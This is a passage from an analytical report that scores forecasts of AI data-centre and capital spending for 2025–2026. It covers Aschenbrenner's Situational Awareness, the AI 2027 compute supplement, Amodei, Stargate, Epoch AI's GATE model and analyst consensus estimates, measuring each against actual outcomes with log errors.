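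The forecast was most clearly wrong about Oracle. Dean expected larger rivals to crowd out smaller American owners, among which he counted Oracle and CoreWeave. Instead, OpenAI and other AI developers turned to them for capacity, and Oracle's share of the five companies' capex rose from 4% in 2024 to about 10% in 2026.

Capex shares are only a rough guide to shares of computing capacity, because companies pay different amounts for the same computing power and Amazon's capex includes warehouses. In Dean's estimates for 2024, Google paid about $22,000 per H100e because it designs its own chips, while Microsoft paid $39,000. Each dollar therefore bought Google more capacity, which makes a fall in Google's share look even less likely.

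He expected xAI to make the largest relative gain, from 2% of world capacity to 9%, with hardware spending of around $100 billion by 2027. He also assumed xAI would use all its computing power itself. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of xAI's two main data centres, and part of the other, for up to $15 billion a year.

### The leading company's computing bill

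Dean based the finances of OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, on OpenAI's. His forecast of its yearly spending on computing was exactly right for 2025 and somewhat low for 2026. The supplement contains two versions of this forecast, shown here in billions of dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial projections | 6 | 16 | 40 | 100 |
| Projections of compute use | 5.4 | 12.5 | 30 | 120 |
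| OpenAI | – | 16 | 50 (planned) | – |

OpenAI's 2025 figure comes from media reports cited by Epoch AI. The 2026 figure comes from testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes it as a commitment.

The financial projection has a log error of −0.22 against $50 billion. Because that path grows 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI's spending is only about three months ahead of it. The version in the section on compute use has log errors of −0.25 for 2025 and −0.51 for 2026. Dean doesn't explain why the two differ. The financial projection, which is the higher one, is better to score because it comes from the supplement's final section, which deals specifically with costs and revenue.

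The result also depends on treating OpenAI as the leader. Anthropic's cloud computing bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, and was on course to reach about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Dean's figure for 2025 is more than twice Anthropic's actual figure, but he explicitly assumed that OpenAI would lead, and the forecast starts from OpenAI's costs.

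These bills are mostly rent. Rent spreads the cost of the hardware over several years and also covers electricity and the owner's profit, so the bills cannot be added to the five companies' capex.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain is "building the biggest datacenters the world has ever seen" by late 2025, large enough to train a model with about 500 times the computation used for GPT-4. But in Dean's supplement, the leading company rents most of its capacity and starts building its own data centres only in late 2026. It then spends about $90 billion to acquire 6% of the world's capacity. That is $15,000 per H100e, which is Dean's hardware price for 2027, so the buildings would cost extra.

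Dean's figures also imply that the data centres OpenBrain was using by late 2025, whoever owned them, would have cost roughly $60–95 billion, about four to six times the $16 billion computing bill he projected for the year. He gives the company 9% of 18 million H100e, or about 1.6 million. The estimate uses his hardware prices for 2024 and 2025 and adds buildings and power at his 2025 ratio.

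## Scenarios whose spending has to be inferred

Aschenbrenner and Dean both published totals for worldwide AI investment. Most other scenario writing from 2023 to 2025 gives only a figure for a single training run, data centre project or fundraising plan, or no figure at all. Any spending path inferred from such a figure depends heavily on the reader's assumptions. For example, one set of 2024 forecasts by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, is consistent with anywhere from $100 billion to $5 trillion of AI investment in 2026.

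### Three steps from a story to a spending path

The first step is to turn what the scenario describes into a cost. "The cost of a model" can mean the rent for its final training run (about $100 million for GPT-4), the price of the whole cluster (about five times that) or everything the developer spends on research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about 10% went to the final training runs of released models.

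These costs can move in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI expected its spending on research and development computing to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An estimate based only on the final training run of OpenAI's newest model would have wrongly suggested that its spending was falling.

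The second step is to assign the cost to a year. Data centres take a year or two to build, so much of the money for a model that appears in 2026 is spent in 2025 or earlier. The choice of year matters more when costs grow quickly. If they triple every year, an error of one year changes the forecast by a factor of three.

The third step is to scale from one project to the whole industry, which requires knowing the project's share of the total. Even the largest buyers of computing have small shares. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's conversion of the company's power capacity, while the world had about 20 million at the end of 2025. A reader who knew OpenAI's exact costs would still have to guess the spending on more than 90% of the world's capacity.

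The errors from the three steps multiply. If each step is off by a factor of two in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of eight.

### Amodei's training clusters

The earliest version of Amodei's forecast is in a 2023 conversation published by the venture capital firm a16z. He repeated it in April 2024 (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars*) and in mid-2024 (Tom's Hardware, *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*). The most detailed version, from November 2024, is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. The figures are in billions of dollars.

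| Date of forecast | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 1 | several, perhaps 10 | – | – |
| April 2024 | about 1 | 5–10 | 5–10 | – |
| Mid-2024 | about 1 | 10 or 100 | 10 or 100 | 10 or 100 |
| November 2024 | about 1 | "a few" | above 10 | 100 |

In the mid-2024 version, Amodei expected costs to reach "ten or a hundred billion" at some point in those three years. His figure for 2025 was lower by November, when he also said his 2024 figure could be off by a factor of three in either direction.

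The November version is the best to work through because it has a separate figure for each year, but it mixes two kinds of cost. Amodei began with the cost of "models that exist now or are being trained now" and ended with "hundred billion dollar clusters". The trade publication DCD reported all the figures as data centre costs, which is a reasonable interpretation, but his earlier statements were clearly about training runs.

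The table below shows the lowest and highest paths that the November figures reasonably allow, taking "a few" as three and "above 10" as ten.

| | 2025, low | 2025, high | 2026, low | 2026, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading cluster ($ billion) | 3 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Multiplier for the whole industry | 10 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Implied world AI investment ($ billion) | 30 | 2,500 | 100 | 5,000 |
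| Actual, middle estimate ($ billion) | 490 | 490 | 890 | 890 |

In the low path, Amodei's figures are the purchase prices of clusters, and companies pay for each cluster in the year he named. In the high path, his 2025 and 2026 figures are the rental costs of training runs. Multiplying them by five, the ratio of cluster price to rental cost for GPT-4, gives clusters costing $15 billion and $50 billion. Companies also pay a year early, so 2025 spending buys the $50 billion cluster for 2026, and 2026 spending buys the $100 billion cluster for 2027. The $100 billion figure needs no conversion because Amodei was explicitly describing a cluster.

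The low multiplier, ten, assumes that five leading developers each buy one such cluster and together account for half of the industry's spending. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing goes to other users, so ten is close to a minimum. The high multiplier comes from 2024, when the largest cluster was xAI's Colossus 1, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. At Aschenbrenner's prices, it would have cost about $5 billion. World AI investment that year was about $240 billion, or 48 times as much.

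The high figure is 83 times the low one for 2025 and 50 times for 2026. The log error of the 2026 forecast could be anywhere from −2.19 to +1.73, compared with −0.58 for *Situational Awareness*.

Using only the growth in Amodei's figures narrows the range, because the growth rate is the same whether they refer to runs or clusters, as long as they all refer to the same thing. His figures rise about threefold in 2025 and a little more than threefold in 2026. If world AI investment had grown at that rate from $240 billion, it would have reached $720 billion in 2025 and $2.4 trillion in 2026, far above the actual totals. But if total investment only doubles when the largest clusters triple, as Aschenbrenner assumed, the totals would be $480 billion and $960 billion, within 8% of the middle estimates. This close match depends more on Aschenbrenner's assumption than on Amodei's forecast, which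 can't be scored as a forecast of industry spending.

It is easier to score as a forecast about the leading developers, though the verdict still depends on the kind of cost:

- **Training runs: too high for 2025.** Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI implies about $500 million for the final runs of all the models it released between spring 2024 and spring 2025, including GPT-4.5. GPT-5's run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, so it probably cost well under "a few billion". Other developers may have spent more.
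- **Clusters: too low for 2025 and right for 2026.** Epoch AI lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest in June 2025, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The hardware alone would have cost $7.5 billion at Dean's price for that year. By May 2026 the site had cost $35 billion, according to Tech Jack Solutions' account of Epoch AI's data, which is well "above 10 billion".

Amodei later gave a figure for the whole industry, which makes the third step unnecessary. In February 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the industry was probably building 10–15 gigawatts of computing that year, at a cost of $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year. That comes to $100–225 billion, but this is the yearly cost of using the capacity. Buying it at New Carlisle's price of about $32 billion per gigawatt would cost $320–480 billion. Both ranges are below the low estimate of $690 billion for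 2026, so his estimate is too low whichever cost he meant.

### Shulman's hundred-billion-dollar run

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied how AI could speed up its own development, discussed much larger training runs in the June 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He considered a $1 billion run certain and added, "I think that can go up to a hundred billion." He thought a trillion-dollar run would require building more chip factories.

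Shulman gave no years for these amounts, but he thought advanced AI was most likely to arrive over the next ten years, because companies could not keep shifting resources into AI so quickly for longer than that. Going from GPT-4's $100 million to $100 billion is a thousandfold increase, which requires spending to double every year for ten years or quadruple every year for five. Shulman also cited Epoch AI's finding that training budgets had recently been doubling about every six months. At that rate, the $100 billion run would happen in mid-2028.

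The forecast is also conditional, because Shulman expected companies to decide on each increase according to how risky it looked and how much revenue the last one had brought in. His spending path therefore cannot be scored for 2024 to 2026.

His argument about supply is easier to check. Nvidia's revenue was about $25 billion a year at the time, and he thought existing factories could raise AI chip production more than tenfold by making fewer chips of other kinds. By mid-2026 Nvidia expected $91 billion in a single quarter, an annual rate nearly 15 times higher than the earlier figure. Some of that increase came from higher prices and new capacity, but a shortage of factories did not keep spending from growing as much as he thought possible.

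### Altman's seven trillion dollars

The $7 trillion attributed to Sam Altman comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report of February 2024. *Watch Out Nvidia* (2024), a blog post, quotes the original wording as "a project possibly requiring up to $7 trillion". Fortune (2024) calculated that this was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023.

The money was mainly meant to increase the supply of chips. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman seeking $7 trillion to solve the global chip shortage*, it would have paid for new factories or gone to existing chip makers, with OpenAI as a customer. Much of it would have been borrowed, and the project might have taken several years.

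Nobody said over how many years the $7 trillion would be spent. Split evenly over five years, it would be $1.4 trillion a year, 57% above the middle estimate of AI investment in 2026. Over ten years, it would be $700 billion a year, 21% below that estimate. Neither comparison is fair, because the AI investment estimate does not count chip factories separately.

The $7 trillion figure cannot be scored as a forecast because it was the reported upper limit of a fundraising plan, and a person can seek money without expecting to get it all. The figure also came from unnamed sources, so there is no published forecast by Altman to test.

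### Stargate's half a trillion

Stargate has a clearer schedule. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced in January 2025 that they would invest $500 billion over four years, an average of $125 billion a year. According to TechYes' *Sam altman stargate ai data center plan hype funding*, the first year required $100 billion, while SoftBank had about $30 billion in cash and Oracle had $11 billion.

OpenAI and SoftBank each initially put in $19 billion for a 40% share, as reported in Futuriom's *Stargate Mysteries Multiply* (2025). If the other partners paid at the same rate, the total would have been $47.5 billion, less than half of the first-year target. The rest would have had to come from borrowing or later contributions. Six months after the announcement, Stargate had spent only a fraction of the money, wrote Haddon, in *Can Stargate actually spend $500 billion in 4 years?*

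The amount spent since then depends partly on what "Stargate" means. The joint venture had no staff and had developed no data centres by February 2026, according to unnamed sources in Wallstreetcn's *A year after the White House press conference* (2026). But OpenAI also uses the name for data centres that its partners are building for it. In September 2025, the plans for these data centres totalled nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years (Fortune, 2025).

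By April 2026 Stargate had seven sites with over 9 gigawatts of planned capacity, and only the one in Abilene, Texas, was operating, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Construction there began in the second quarter of 2024, before Stargate was announced. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Abilene's capacity at 824 megawatts in November. That would cost a little under $30 billion at New Carlisle's price per gigawatt, or about $47 billion at the price implied by Stargate's plans.

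If Stargate's announced spending were spread evenly, it would have reached about $235 billion by early December 2026. The six unfinished sites would have to account for nearly $190 billion of that, but in April most of them were still at the foundation or steel-frame stage. Chips make up most of the cost and arrive late in construction. The announced pace was almost certainly too high for the first two years, and the $100 billion figure for the first year was much too high.

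It is too early to score the full $500 billion. Epoch AI expects five of the six unfinished sites to be complete in the last quarter of 2028, and judged in April there was still time to finish the project by 2029. If the project is finished by then, most of the spending will come in the second half of the period.

A slow start for Stargate did not necessarily reduce industry spending. For example, OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, but Microsoft took a 900-megawatt site next door. Oracle will own the hardware at five of the seven Stargate sites, so its capital spending should already include most of what the project spends on chips.

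### GATE's optimal investment

The largest figure by far comes from GATE, an economic model by Epoch AI. GATE simulates how spending on computing leads to automation, and how the resulting economic growth pays for more computing. With the default settings, simulated AI investment starts at 20% of world economic output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025). *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives $25 trillion for 2025, about 51 times the actual total of $490 billion.

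GATE calculates how much investment would be best, not how much is likely. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a "benevolent social planner" who chooses investment for the whole economy to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do all their work, spending $25 trillion to make that happen sooner could be worthwhile for society. By default, the planner also knows in advance how much automation a given amount of computing will make possible.

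Real investors don't have that knowledge, and AI companies keep only part of the benefits they create. When Potlogea and Ho adjusted the model for both, its figure for AI investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still about 30 times the actual level. They suggested other explanations for the gap, such as expected regulation or taxes, but could not settle on a main cause. They treated the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accepted that the model might be wrong in ways investors can see.

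Epoch AI itself called the $20 trillion unrealistic and advised against treating the model's results as precise predictions, so the figure is not scoreable. Scored as a forecast, the $25 trillion would have a log error of +3.9, by far the worst result in this comparison. Readers could understandably mistake the model's investment results for forecasts, because Epoch AI's announcement introduces them with the phrase "GATE predicts".

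### Capabilities without a price

Some well-known scenarios describe what AI will be able to do without giving any figure that a reader could use to estimate spending. One is Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, about the benefits of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel tried to infer spending from that forecast when he spoke to Amodei in February 2026. Patel argued that if such AI was one to three years away, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of computing by 2029 at the latest. Amodei disagreed. He still thought the technology was probably that close, but he was much less sure how soon it would bring in trillions of dollars of revenue, and thought the delay could be one to five years.

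That delay matters because companies have to order computing a year or two ahead. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If Amodei assumed the same growth for two more years, he could order $1 trillion a year of computing for the end of 2027. But if revenue then reached only $800 billion, Anthropic would go bankrupt. Amodei concluded that a company in this position should plan for hundreds of billions of dollars, not trillions. Fortune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (2026) covers the same argument.

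Patel and Amodei started from the same forecast of AI capabilities but reached spending levels at least ten times apart. Readers can't choose between those levels from a scenario's capability forecast alone. They also need to know how quickly its author expects revenue to follow and how much risk the author expects buyers to take.

This leaves *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* as the only scenarios here with worldwide totals to score for 2025 and 2026. The sample is small, and it is unusual because both works give yearly figures. Other writers may have imagined much more or much less spending, but their scenarios don't show how much.

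## Analysts, survey forecasters and simple trends over the same years

Analysts underestimated 2026 spending by more than Aschenbrenner and Dean did. In September 2024, three months after *Situational Awareness* came out, analysts expected the largest cloud companies to spend $284 billion on capex in 2026. The four companies excluding Oracle are now on course to spend about $730 billion. Banks and consultancies also had to keep raising their forecasts. From early 2025, assuming that growth would continue at its latest yearly rate gave more accurate forecasts than most of theirs.

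### Consensus estimates

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, consensus estimates implied that capex would grow by roughly 20% that year, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). It grew by more than 50% in both years. In *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion*, Kindig (2026) gives a higher starting estimate for 2024, about $200 billion or 30% growth, but that was still about $50 billion too low.

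Estimates for 2026 started further from the outcome and rose for two years. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Date of estimate | Capex expected in 2026 | Companies | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 284 | Largest cloud companies | −0.94 |
| Start of 2025 | about 314 | Largest cloud companies | −0.84 |
| August 2025 | over 400 | The four | −0.60 |
| December 2025 | 527 | Largest cloud companies | −0.33 |
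| January 2026 | almost 500 | The four and Apple | −0.38 |
| April 2026 | 622 | Largest cloud companies | −0.16 |
| August 2026 | 799 | All five | −0.02 |

The September 2024 estimate comes from Kindig and the December 2025 one from Goldman Sachs. The figure for the start of 2025 is calculated from Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, which put a later consensus of $518 billion at 65% above it. Nguyen and Bary reported the August 2025 expectation in *A $400 billion bonanza?* The next two estimates come from Otto's *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview* (2026) and a later article by Otto (2026). The last is the sum of two half-year figures in Barron's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026). The log errors use $730 billion as the outcome, except the last, which uses $815 billion because that estimate includes Oracle. Some of the other estimates may include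 Oracle too, in which case their errors are slightly larger than shown.

The August 2025 estimate for 2026 was close to the $410 billion that the four companies spent in 2025. Analysts at Roth Capital Partners called the estimate conservative at the time.

Analysts kept expecting capex growth to slow. Goldman Sachs reported that capex grew by 75% in the third quarter of 2025, and that analysts expected growth to fall to 49% in the next quarter and 25% by the end of 2026. Instead, the four companies' guidance implies growth of about 78% for 2026 as a whole.

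Analysts also tended to raise their estimates only after the companies raised their guidance. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta announced plans with a combined midpoint of $505 billion. Analysts had expected $371 billion, according to Kindig. The companies' early guidance was too low in both 2025 and 2026, so estimates that followed it were also too low.

Revisions for 2027 have been larger still. Barron's found that consensus estimates for the five companies' 2027 financial years had risen by an average of 183% from the initial forecasts, compared with an average of 33% over the past decade. The increases ranged from 78% for Microsoft to 266% for Alphabet, whose estimate rose from $82 billion to $301 billion.

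Even the usual revision of 33% means that initial estimates were too low, with a log error of about −0.29 against the later figure. The average revision of 183% corresponds to a log error of −1.04. That average gives Oracle the same weight as Amazon, and weighting the companies by their expected spending would lower it to roughly 160%. These figures measure how much analysts changed their estimates, since nobody yet knows what the companies will spend in 2027.

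The latest estimates again show a slowdown. In August 2026, the consensus forecast for the four companies' 2027 capex was $934.5 billion, about 28% above their 2026 guidance at the time. Vanguard's chart shows capex almost flat from 2027 to 2030, at between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion.

### Bank and consultancy forecasts

In November 2025, UBS's *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex* forecast worldwide AI capex of $423 billion for 2025 and $571 billion for 2026. UBS had previously forecast $500 billion for 2026, the same figure Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. UBS expected growth of 35% in 2026, compared with 82% in the middle estimates of AI investment.

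UBS's 2025 figure is 4% below even the low estimate for that year, so UBS may have used a slightly narrower definition of AI investment. Its 2026 forecast is 17% below the low estimate, and a narrower definition alone probably does not explain that miss. UBS expected $1.3 trillion by 2030 and argued that its numbers were realistic and not too bullish, noting that $1.3 trillion would be around 1% of world GDP, compared with 1.5% to 4.5% in earlier infrastructure booms.

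Goldman Sachs made a similar comparison the following month, with a better result. It calculated that hyperscaler capex would have to reach $700 billion in 2026 to match the late-1990s telecoms boom at its peak, relative to the size of the economy. Based on past booms, it said, spending could exceed the $527 billion consensus by up to $200 billion. The resulting total of $727 billion is almost exactly the four companies' latest guidance. But Goldman presented this as possible extra spending, and its actual forecasts in January 2026 were $539 billion for 2026 and $629 billion for 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Its strategists now expect 2027 spending to be about twice that January forecast.

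McKinsey's *The cost of compute* came out in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. It projected that the world would need to invest $5.2 trillion in AI data centres by 2030, with scenarios ranging from $3.7 trillion to $7.9 trillion. The article has no yearly spending figures, but its capacity figures imply a path:

- **Cost.** The $5.2 trillion pays for 125 gigawatts of new AI capacity, or about $42 billion per gigawatt.
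- **Timing.** McKinsey's *Data center demands* shows yearly additions rising from 13 gigawatts in 2025 to 31 gigawatts in 2030. Steady growth between those figures would be 19% a year and would produce almost the same total.
- **Spending.** This gives about $540 billion in 2025 and $640 billion in 2026.

McKinsey's implied figure for 2025 is about 10% above the middle estimate, and its figure for 2026 is 28% below. If companies pay for capacity a year before it opens, the 2026 figure rises to about $770 billion, which is still too low.

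On the middle estimates, AI investment will total about $1.4 trillion across 2025 and 2026. If spending then stayed at its 2026 level through 2030, the six-year total would be $4.9 trillion, close to McKinsey's main projection. For the total to match the $3.7 trillion scenario, yearly spending would have to fall by about a third from its 2026 level.

Later forecasts were much higher. In June 2026, Goldman Sachs expected the four companies alone to spend $5.3 trillion by 2030, according to investingLive's *AI infrastructure spend on track to rival world's largest economies* (2026). That is more than McKinsey had projected for the whole world.

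451 Research, part of S&P Global, raised its forecast for AI infrastructure sales up to 2030 by 25%, partly because its earlier forecast had relied on guidance from suppliers, which then sold more than they had predicted (S&P Global, *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded*, 2026). Market researchers therefore made much the same mistake as the financial analysts.

The next table compares forecasts for 2026, in billions of dollars, with the consensus estimate closest in date. Each log error is calculated against the quantity being forecast, which is worldwide AI investment ($890 billion) for the scenarios, UBS and McKinsey, and capex ($730 billion) for the analysts.

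| | Date | Forecast for 2026 | Log error | Consensus estimate | Log error of consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | 500 | −0.58 | 284 | −0.94 |
| Dean | April 2025 | 600 | −0.39 | 314 | −0.84 |
| McKinsey (implied) | April 2025 | 640 | −0.33 | 314 | −0.84 |
| UBS | November 2025 | 571 | −0.44 | 527 | −0.33 |

Both scenarios' forecasts were much closer to actual spending than analysts' forecasts at the time, and Dean's was also closer than the one UBS made seven months later. McKinsey's implied figure was slightly closer than Dean's, but it was based on a higher starting level and much slower growth.

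The scenarios' advantage is smaller for 2025. In September 2024, analysts expected $253 billion of capex in 2025, a log error of −0.48, while Aschenbrenner's was −0.58. Analysts started from accurate accounts of current spending, whereas most of Aschenbrenner's error came from his starting figure. His growth rate was better than theirs, but it outweighed the starting error only in the second year.

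### What the sceptics of 2024 predicted

The best-known sceptics of 2024 mostly argued that AI spending would not pay off, not that it would stop. Capex figures can test only a prediction that it would stop, because companies can keep raising their spending for years on something that never earns back its cost.

David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia made the payback argument in *AI’s $600B Question* (2024), published in the same month as *Situational Awareness*. He doubled Nvidia's expected yearly sales because chips are about half the cost of an AI data centre. He then doubled the result because companies that buy computing power need a profit margin of their own. This gave $600 billion, which implies that he started with Nvidia sales of $150 billion a year.

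Cahn then assumed generous AI revenue of $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and $5 billion each for six other companies. Even with a few more companies added, the revenue fell about $500 billion short. The same calculation had left a gap of $125 billion nine months earlier, in his essay *AI's $200B Question*. There he described the required revenue as what a year's worth of chips must earn over their lifetime, so the companies did not need to earn it all at once.

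Some critics compared AI data centres to railways, which eventually attracted enough traffic. Cahn replied that a railway owner often has a local monopoly, whereas many companies sell computing power by the hour and compete on price. He added that better chips quickly reduce the value of older ones. He still expected AI to create a lot of economic value and investors to bear most of the losses.

Cahn's estimate of spending on AI data centres, found by doubling $150 billion of Nvidia sales, was $300 billion a year, twice Aschenbrenner's figure for 2024. The two are not strictly comparable, because Cahn's figure includes energy and uses expected future sales. The same calculation with Nvidia's expected sales of $91 billion for the quarter ending in July 2026 gives a required revenue of about $1.5 trillion.

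Cahn made a milder claim about demand, which has not held up so far. He expected Nvidia's next chip to cause a "final surge" in demand, followed by a reset once companies had stockpiled enough chips. Nvidia's sales and the cloud companies' capex have kept growing for more than two years. In mid-2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, still expected Amazon to be short of capacity that year and in 2027, according to Kindig. Cahn gave no date for the reset, so it could still happen.

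Jim Covello, Goldman Sachs's head of global equity research, made a broader case against the spending in an interview for the bank's report *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024). He asked what problem AI could solve that was worth the $1 trillion the industry was about to spend. He argued that the internet had been cheaper than what it replaced from the beginning, while AI was an expensive way to do low-wage work. His team had found that AI updated its company models faster than people did, but at six times the cost. He also doubted that costs would fall quickly, because Nvidia had no serious competitor.

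In the same report, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US productivity by about 0.5% and GDP by about 0.9% over the decade. About 20% of tasks were exposed to AI, and he expected only 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, to be worth automating within ten years. His estimate also allowed for typical cost savings.

Covello said the "massive spend on the AI buildout will continue" because large technology companies felt they had no choice. He did not expect cuts until the economy weakened, and recommended that investors keep holding the companies that supplied the buildout. Acemoglu said basic economics pointed to an investment boom, although some of the money would be wasted.

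Covello correctly expected spending to rise, but it rose faster than he suggested. He expected the AI build-out to cost over $1 trillion in "the next several years". By the middle estimates, AI investment passed that amount within about two years.

### Prediction markets and surveys

Public forecasting questions about capex are too recent, too small or too narrow to show what forecasters expected when the two scenarios came out. Some cover one company for one year, such as Polymarket's *Amazon 2026 capex above ___?* and Accrue's *Will Oracle 2026 capital expenditures be above __?*. A barely traded market, Manifold's *Will combined 2026 AI capex from {AWS, Azure, GCP, Meta, Oracle}*, put the chance of the five companies spending over $300 billion in 2026 at 83%, although they had already spent more than that in 2025.

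The most informative market is Manifold's *Google, Amazon, Meta & Microsoft Total Capex for 2027*, though it too had little trading. In early 2026, traders put a 51% chance on the four spending $600–800 billion in 2027, 23% on more, and 26% on less than $600 billion, which would be a fall from the roughly $650 billion the companies already planned to spend in 2026. The market counts only cash purchases, but even fairly modest growth would probably take the four past $800 billion in 2027.

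The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a 75% chance that capex at the largest technology companies would exceed $500 billion in 2026, according to JLW Newsletter's *AI Forecasting*. The forecast was correct, but the $500 billion threshold was slightly below the consensus in December 2025.

A direct forecast of whether spending would stop came only in August 2026, when FutureSearch's *Will there be a significant pullback in AI capital expenditures* (2026) put the chance of a significant pullback by the end of the year at 13%. Much of that 13% came from uncertainty about the question's wording, because cancelled projects could count as a pullback even if total spending rose. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had all abandoned large data centres after local opposition, but were mostly moving the money to other sites.

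The nearest survey evidence is about revenue. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025, but its survey had no question on capital spending. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. Epoch AI reported an actual figure of $30.4 billion, which gives a log error of −0.64.

Most of these forecasters had worked on or studied AI, and half of the group expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were close to the actual results on most of the AI benchmarks in the survey, so general pessimism about AI does not explain their low revenue forecast.

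About half of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the survey's figure, and it grew to about 4.8 times the year-end total. Applying the forecast growth to $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, still well below the outcome.

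### Growth rates applied to one series

The table applies different growth rates to a single capex series, so the results don't differ in starting level or definition. It uses Vanguard's series because that goes back to 2020, and starts from the 2024 figure of $241 billion, up from $154 billion in 2023. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Growth assumption | Yearly growth factor | 2025 | 2026 | Log error for 2026 |
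|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' 20% | 1.20 | 289 | 347 | −0.81 |
| Average growth from 2020 to 2024 | 1.26 | 303 | 380 | −0.72 |
| Dean's path | 1.49 | 357 | 536 | −0.37 |
| Growth in 2024 repeated | 1.56 | 377 | 590 | −0.27 |
| Aschenbrenner's table | 1.83 | 440 | 803 | +0.03 |
| Aschenbrenner's stated doubling | 2.00 | 482 | 964 | +0.22 |
| *Outcome* | *1.80* | *416* | *777* | – |

The growth in Aschenbrenner's table was almost exactly right. Dean's detailed model of chip supply gave a less accurate growth rate than repeating the previous year's would have, partly because his allowance for data centre infrastructure shrank.

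The analysts' assumption of 20% growth was the worst, but extrapolating from a longer trend was not much better. Growth averaged only 26% a year from 2020 to 2024 because spending dipped in 2023. A good extrapolation therefore depended on recognising that recent growth was a better guide than the longer average.

Forecasting 2026 spending was easier by late 2025. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) found in September that spending over the previous four quarters was 72% higher than in the four before. Applying that growth rate to Vanguard's 2025 figure gives $716 billion for 2026, 8% below the outcome. In December 2025, analysts still expected $527 billion for 2026.

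### How fair the comparison is

Using only growth rates makes Aschenbrenner's forecast look much more accurate. His actual forecast for 2026 has a log error of −0.58. The single series replaces his low starting figure with a correct one, which shrinks the error to +0.03. His growth rate was slightly too high for total capex but slightly too low for AI investment, which is what he was forecasting.

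The table also simplifies by extending the analysts' 20% assumption, which they made for one year at a time, to a second year. This is not unfair to them, because their September 2024 estimates implied growth of only 12% from 2025 to 2026.

The forecasts also relied on different information. Nobody could make a forecast by assuming 2024's growth rate would repeat until the companies published their full-year results in early 2025. That simple forecast had about eight months more information than Aschenbrenner but roughly the same amount as Dean, so it is a fairer test of Dean's model. Analysts update their estimates every quarter, and by August 2026 they were within about 2% of the likely total for that year. Comparing a scenario published in 2024 with that late estimate would be misleading, and so would comparing it with the 2027 estimates that analysts have since abandoned.

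Vanguard's 2026 figure is partly a forecast, and its series appears to count only cash purchases. Using the earlier five-company series instead makes little difference and leaves the errors in the same order. On that series, the log errors for 2026 are −0.79 for 20% growth, −0.36 for Dean's path, −0.18 for repeating 2024's growth and +0.05 for the growth in Aschenbrenner's table.

All these results come from one boom, which favours anyone who expected fast growth to continue. The same rule of repeating the previous year's change would have failed a year earlier. Vanguard's series fell by 3% in 2023, so the rule would have given $149 billion for 2024, when the companies spent $241 billion. The analysts' 20% growth would have given a closer figure of $185 billion.

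## Spending measured in chips and power instead of dollars

Both scenarios forecast too few AI chips for 2026 as well as too little spending. Buyers received computing power equal to about 14 million Nvidia H100s in 2025 and will probably receive about 35 million in 2026. Dean had expected 11 million and 25 million. His estimate of the cost per unit was close to right, so he underestimated spending almost entirely because he expected too few chips. Aschenbrenner's figures for 2025 imply about the right number of chips but far too little spending on each one.

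### Units and cost per unit

Spending is the product of two quantities:

**Spending = units bought × cost per unit**

Because the two multiply, their log errors add:

**Log error of spending = ln(forecast units / actual units) + ln(forecast cost / actual cost)**

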